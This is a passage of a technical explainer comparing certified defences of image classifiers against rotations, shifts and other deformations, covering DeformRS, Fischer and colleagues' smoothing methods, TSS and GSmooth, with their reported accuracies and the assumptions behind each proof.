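The ImageNet figure for 10 degrees is low mainly because the smoothed classifier labels only 40 per cent of the photographs correctly to begin with. Requiring a certificate for 10 degrees costs just one more percentage point. (The paper also lists certificates for 180 degrees from noise of ±90 degrees. Its own theorem rules these out, so that row must contain a mistake.)

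Separate networks for shifts of up to 5 pixels had certified accuracies of 99.2 per cent on MNIST, 88.8 on CIFAR-10 and 48.2 on ImageNet.

For the cosine basis, Alfarra and colleagues used k = 2, which gives eight weights. They certified 91.7 per cent of MNIST images and 69.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.2 in these weights. The paper's text gives 80 per cent for CIFAR-10, but its table shows a figure that high only at radius 0.1. To illustrate the radius, they show samples from inside it, including visibly stretched digits and rippled photographs.

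They also applied the theorem to dense fields by giving every pixel its own random offset. At a radius of 2 pixels, certified accuracy was 90.2 per cent on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports 69.5 per cent in the table but 60 per cent in the text.

That radius is much smaller than it sounds, because it limits the ℓ2 norm of the whole field. Shifting a 28 × 28 digit by s pixels moves all 784 pixels, so the field has a norm of 28s. A radius of 2 therefore covers a shift of only 0.07 pixel. It would also cover moving a 4 × 4 patch by half a pixel, since √16 × 0.5 = 2. A two-pixel shift of the whole digit would need a radius of 56. (The paper's formula gives about 40, because it leaves the 2 under the square root.)

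More noise helps only up to a point, because independent offsets scramble the image. On MNIST, doubling the noise from 1.4 to 2.8 pixels cut certified accuracy at radius 2 from 90.2 to 69.0 per cent. CIFAR-10 images remain recognisable under more noise, and Alfarra and colleagues suggest that colour still identifies many objects when their shapes are lost. At their highest noise level, about 14 pixels on a 32-pixel image, the average certified radius was 14.6. This corresponds to a shift of less than half a pixel, and the classifier labelled only about half of the images correctly.

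### Who holds the original image

For an attacker's change ξ, the classifier in DeformRS's theorem averages the network's output over

x deformed once, with parameters φ + ξ + ε,

where φ is the starting setting, ε is the random noise and x is the original image. The attacker's change and the noise are added together before any resampling takes place. The theorem therefore covers a system that still holds x and lets the attacker choose only the parameters.

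Suppose an attacker shifts a photograph 5 pixels to the left, so that five columns leave the frame, and one of the random copies is shifted 5 pixels back. In DeformRS's definition, the two shifts cancel and the network sees the complete photograph. But a classifier that receives only the shifted image can't recover the five missing columns.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that this is a more relaxed form of certification. They consider it useful for simulators and generative models, where an attacker may control the settings a program uses to draw an image. But the 91.8 and 39 per cent figures are not guarantees for a photograph that was already rotated before the classifier received it.

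### Two rotations are not one

The missing columns are an extreme case of a more general problem, which is that two successive shifts can give a different image from a single shift by the same total distance. In the image with the black left half and the white right half, shifting one pixel to the left gives the four pixels around the edge in each row the values 0, 0, 1, 1. Shifting by half a pixel twice gives 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, because each resampling averages neighbouring pixels. Over all 224 rows, the two results differ by about 5.3 in ℓ2 norm.

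Rotations have the same problem. Turning an image by 15 degrees twice doesn't give quite the same pixels as turning it once by 30, and turning it back doesn't restore the original. But the argument about overlapping ranges of angles assumes that rotating an already rotated photograph gives the same image as rotating the original once by the sum of the two angles.

The difficulty comes from the pixel grid, which a point cloud (the list of positions in space that a laser scanner records) doesn't have. Rotating a point cloud changes the coordinates themselves, so two rotations about the same axis equal a single rotation by the sum of their angles, apart from rounding. Smoothing over the rotation angle can then certify a classifier that receives the rotated cloud, although rotations about different axes don't add up in this way.

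Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, first tested a defence that ignores the error. They took standard networks, let an attacker choose the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees, and had the smoothed classifier vote over 1,000 rotated copies of the attacked image. Smoothing raised accuracy on the attacked images from 26 to 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 56 to 76 per cent on ImageNet. The attacker had chosen the angles against the unsmoothed network, so an attack on the smoothed classifier might do better. Fischer and colleagues call this version a heuristic defence and claim no certificate for it. Using DeformRS on images that are already deformed would be much the same procedure.

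### Absorbing the error with pixel noise

Fischer and colleagues combine two kinds of smoothing to get a proof. The program rotates the received image by 50 to 200 random angles. For each rotated image, it uses a Gaussian pixel certificate, computed from thousands of noisy samples, to check that the label is stable within an ℓ2 radius E. If the interpolation error is smaller than E, it can't change any of these labels, and the votes over the angles give a certificate in degrees.

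The error may exceed E for a few random angles. If this happens with probability at most ρ, the program subtracts ρ from the top class's share and adds it to the runner-up's before calculating the range. Finding E is harder, because the error depends on the original image and the classifier receives only the deformed one.

One of their methods, DistSPT, estimates E in advance from training images. An E of 0.45 was enough for at least 99 per cent of MNIST images, and 0.55 for the same share of CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, E had to be 0.95 to cover 75 per cent of images and 1.35 to cover 99 per cent, even though the program blurs the images and masks their borders to reduce the error. A larger E makes the pixel certificates harder to obtain, so certified accuracy for 30-degree rotations fell from 12 per cent at E = 0.95 to 6 per cent at E = 1.35. On a subset of ImageNet with ten broad classes,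 it was 50 per cent at E = 1.35.

For ImageNet, searching for the largest error over all attack angles took too long, so Fischer and colleagues tried ten random angles per image instead. They point out that the resulting certificates hold only against an attacker who also picks angles at random. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 certificates don't have this restriction.

Their other method, IndivSPT, uses only the received image and a limit on the rotation to calculate which originals could have produced that image. Suppose a received pixel has the value 0.9 and was interpolated from two old pixels with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Both old values must lie between 0 and 1, so the first lies between (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.875 and 1. The program combines such limits from all the pixels and repeats the calculation with the narrower ranges. If no value fits for some range of angles, the attacker can't have used those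 angles. The program then calculates a bound on the interpolation error from the originals that remain possible.

The smoothed classifier correctly labelled 82 per cent of MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, and certified for 81 per cent that the original would have received the same label. For shifts of up to one pixel, the figures were 75 and 59 per cent. The ranges are often too wide on larger images, so Fischer and colleagues report these results only for MNIST.

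This proof gives a recipient more information than most deformation certificates do. DeepG, for example, certifies test images whose originals are available. A user can expect similar accuracy on new images from the same source, but can't prove anything about a particular image that may already have been rotated.

### TSS and resolvable transformations

Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, sort image transformations by whether applying them twice is equivalent to applying them once. They call a transformation resolvable if, for every image x and all parameters α and β, there is a single parameter γ with

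φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ).

Here φ(x, α) is the image x transformed with parameter α, and γ may depend on α and β but not on x. The full definition also requires γ to vary smoothly and reversibly with β. Gaussian blur is resolvable because blurring with a radius of 3 and then 4 is the same as blurring once with a radius of 5 (the squared radii add, 9 + 16 = 25). For resolvable transformations, smoothing over the parameter gives a certificate for the transformed image itself, with no interpolation error to allow for.

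The paper also treats shifts by whole pixels as resolvable if mirrored content fills the empty border, which is doubtful. Moving a row of four pixels a, b, c, d one pixel to the right with a mirrored border gives a, a, b, c, and moving it back gives a, b, c, c, so d is lost. Wrapping d round to the other side would preserve it. TSS reports a certified accuracy of 50 per cent on ImageNet for shifts of up to 100 pixels, but the proof behind this result requires a property that mirrored borders don't have.

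Rotation and scaling aren't resolvable because of interpolation, so Li and colleagues return to pixel noise and use many small balls instead of one large one. The program rotates the original to a series of closely spaced angles and computes a Gaussian pixel certificate around each rotated image. If every image at an angle in between lies inside a neighbour's ball, and all the balls have the same label, the whole range of angles is certified, and with enough balls this range can span 60 degrees.

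The program still has to show that the balls leave no gaps. It divides the interval between two neighbouring angles into smaller steps and, at each step, measures the pixel distance to both neighbours. It then adds an allowance for how fast the distance could grow between steps, calculated from the contrast along each pixel's path.

For CIFAR-10 rotations, Li and colleagues used 556 angles and 200 checkpoints in each interval. Each checkpoint only requires resampling the image, while each angle requires up to 10,000 runs of the network. The program stops testing an angle as soon as its ball is large enough, and abandons the image if any angle fails. Certification still took about 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

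The resulting certificate applies to a classifier that receives the rotated file, adds pixel noise and votes. Computing the proof still requires the original, from which the program generates all the rotated versions. Content rotated out of the frame at the corners doesn't matter, because the program blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image.

With pixel noise of σ = 0.5, certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations up to 30 degrees was 30.4 per cent. The noise reduced accuracy on clean images to 46.2 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for an undefended network. With σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 55.6 per cent, but certified accuracy fell to 9.8 per cent because the balls were too small.

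Under the strongest rotation attacks in the study, the certified classifier kept an accuracy of 37.8 per cent, hardly more than the undefended network's 37.0 per cent. The difference was much larger on CIFAR-10, also with rotations up to 30 degrees, where the certified classifier kept 69.4 per cent and the undefended network 21.4 per cent.

### Learning the transformation

TSS needs a separate mathematical analysis for each kind of transformation. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training a neural network to imitate the transformation. The network encodes the image and the parameters separately, adds the two encodings, and turns the sum into the transformed image. The addition makes part of the transformation behave as if it were resolvable.

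The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the parameters, and further noise with standard deviation σ₂ to the encoding to cover the part that isn't resolvable. If r is the largest size of that remainder per unit of the parameter, the certified radius is

R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / 2M, with M = √(1/σ₁² + r²/σ₂²).

For r = 0, this is the usual Gaussian formula. With σ₁ = 10 degrees, σ₂ = 0.1 and r = 0.01 per degree, the radius is 29 per cent smaller for the same vote shares.

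The formula certifies the imitation. If the imitation's output differs from that of the real transformation by less than ε, the radius for the real one is at least R(1 − Aε), where A is a constant that depends on the imitating network. The proof therefore requires a bound on the imitation's error that holds for every parameter in the range. An average error on test images wouldn't be enough.

Hao and colleagues can certify changes that TSS doesn't cover, such as zoom blur (44.6 per cent on CIFAR-10) and pixelation (45.3 per cent). These changes average intensities as well as moving them, so they aren't deformations in the sense used here. For rotation and scaling, the learned approach did slightly worse than TSS on every dataset in the comparison. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes, it certified 33.2 per cent of images for rotations up to 10 degrees, compared with 36.7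 per cent for TSS.

### Comparing the figures

The table lists certified accuracy for rotations. The figures for DistSPT come from a variant that estimates E separately for each test image, which gives tighter limits but requires the original image.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10° | CIFAR-10, 30° | ImageNet, 30° | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSS | 70.6% | 63.6% | 30.4% | The certifier has the original |
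| GSmooth | 65.6% | not given | not given | The certifier has the original, and the imitation's error is below a known limit |
| DistSPT | 37% | 22% | 16% (not comparable) | The certifier has the original. On ImageNet, the attacker picks angles at random |
| DeformRS | 91.8% (not comparable) | 87.8% (not comparable) | 34.8% (not comparable) | The classifier itself holds the original |

Much of the gap between DeformRS and TSS on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the pixel noise. DeformRS's classifier classifies clean rotated images, while TSS's has to classify noisy ones because the noise absorbs the interpolation error. The networks and training methods also differ, so the 21 points aren't an exact measure of the noise's effect. Alfarra and colleagues describe TSS and DistSPT as not directly comparable with their method.

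The DistSPT figures come from a corrected version of the paper. After publication, Fischer and colleagues fixed a bug in their code that the TSS researchers had pointed out, so the figures in older comparisons may differ.

### Images from a different source

A TSS certificate for rotation is valid for any image because the program calculates the distances and votes for that image alone. On unfamiliar images, the classifier may make more errors and receive fewer certificates, but those certificates are as reliable as the ones for familiar images.

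When DistSPT uses an advance estimate of E, its limit holds only for a share of images from the same source as the training data. Interpolation errors grow with contrast between neighbouring pixels. If a user estimates E on soft, slightly blurred photographs and then certifies sharp scans of printed text, the true error may often exceed E. The program would still issue certificates, but they would not be valid proofs.

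Li and colleagues also measured ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two collections of test photographs with added corruptions such as fog, snow and frost. They used a classifier trained for a combination of blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, and tested it at the highest level of corruption.

| Images | Undefended | AugMix | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 53.9% | 65.6% | 67.4% |
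| ImageNet-C | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |

AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered copies of each image, provides no certificate. The results suggest that training for certified transformations can help with some unfamiliar changes, but they are accuracies on particular corrupted images and don't guarantee similar accuracy under other fog or snow.

### Deformations that remain uncovered

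All these methods require someone to choose the family of deformations in advance. A certificate for rotations doesn't cover a thin-plate spline, even one that moves every pixel less than the certified rotation would. The dense-field version of DeformRS includes every family, but its radius of 2 allows only 16 pixels to move by half a pixel each, while ADef and stAdv can move many more.

Combinations of deformations are also difficult to certify. Fischer and colleagues note that the parameters add when two rotations or two shifts are applied in a row, but not when rotations and shifts are combined. Moving an object to the right and then turning the picture by 90 degrees puts the object in a different place from turning the picture first. TSS certifies rotation together with a change of brightness, but its results don't include rotation together with shifts, the combination that Engstrom and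 colleagues found so damaging. A grid with 556 values for the angle and for each of the two shifts would have about 172 million points, and each would need its own pixel certificate.

DeformRS can certify such combinations by randomising the six affine parameters. For combined rotations up to 10 degrees, scaling up to 20 per cent and shifts of about 4 to 5 pixels, certified accuracy was 79.8 per cent on MNIST and 50.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. These figures, too, apply only to a system that has access to the original image.

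An attacker may also add noise after deforming the image. Li and colleagues certify rotation, brightness and additive noise together, with a certified accuracy of 26.6 per cent on ImageNet for rotations up to 30 degrees. But their certificate only covers noise with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.05, enough to change a single colour value by 13 steps out of 255. Rounding the pixel values to save a rotated 224 × 224 colour photograph typically introduces an error with a norm of about 0.4.
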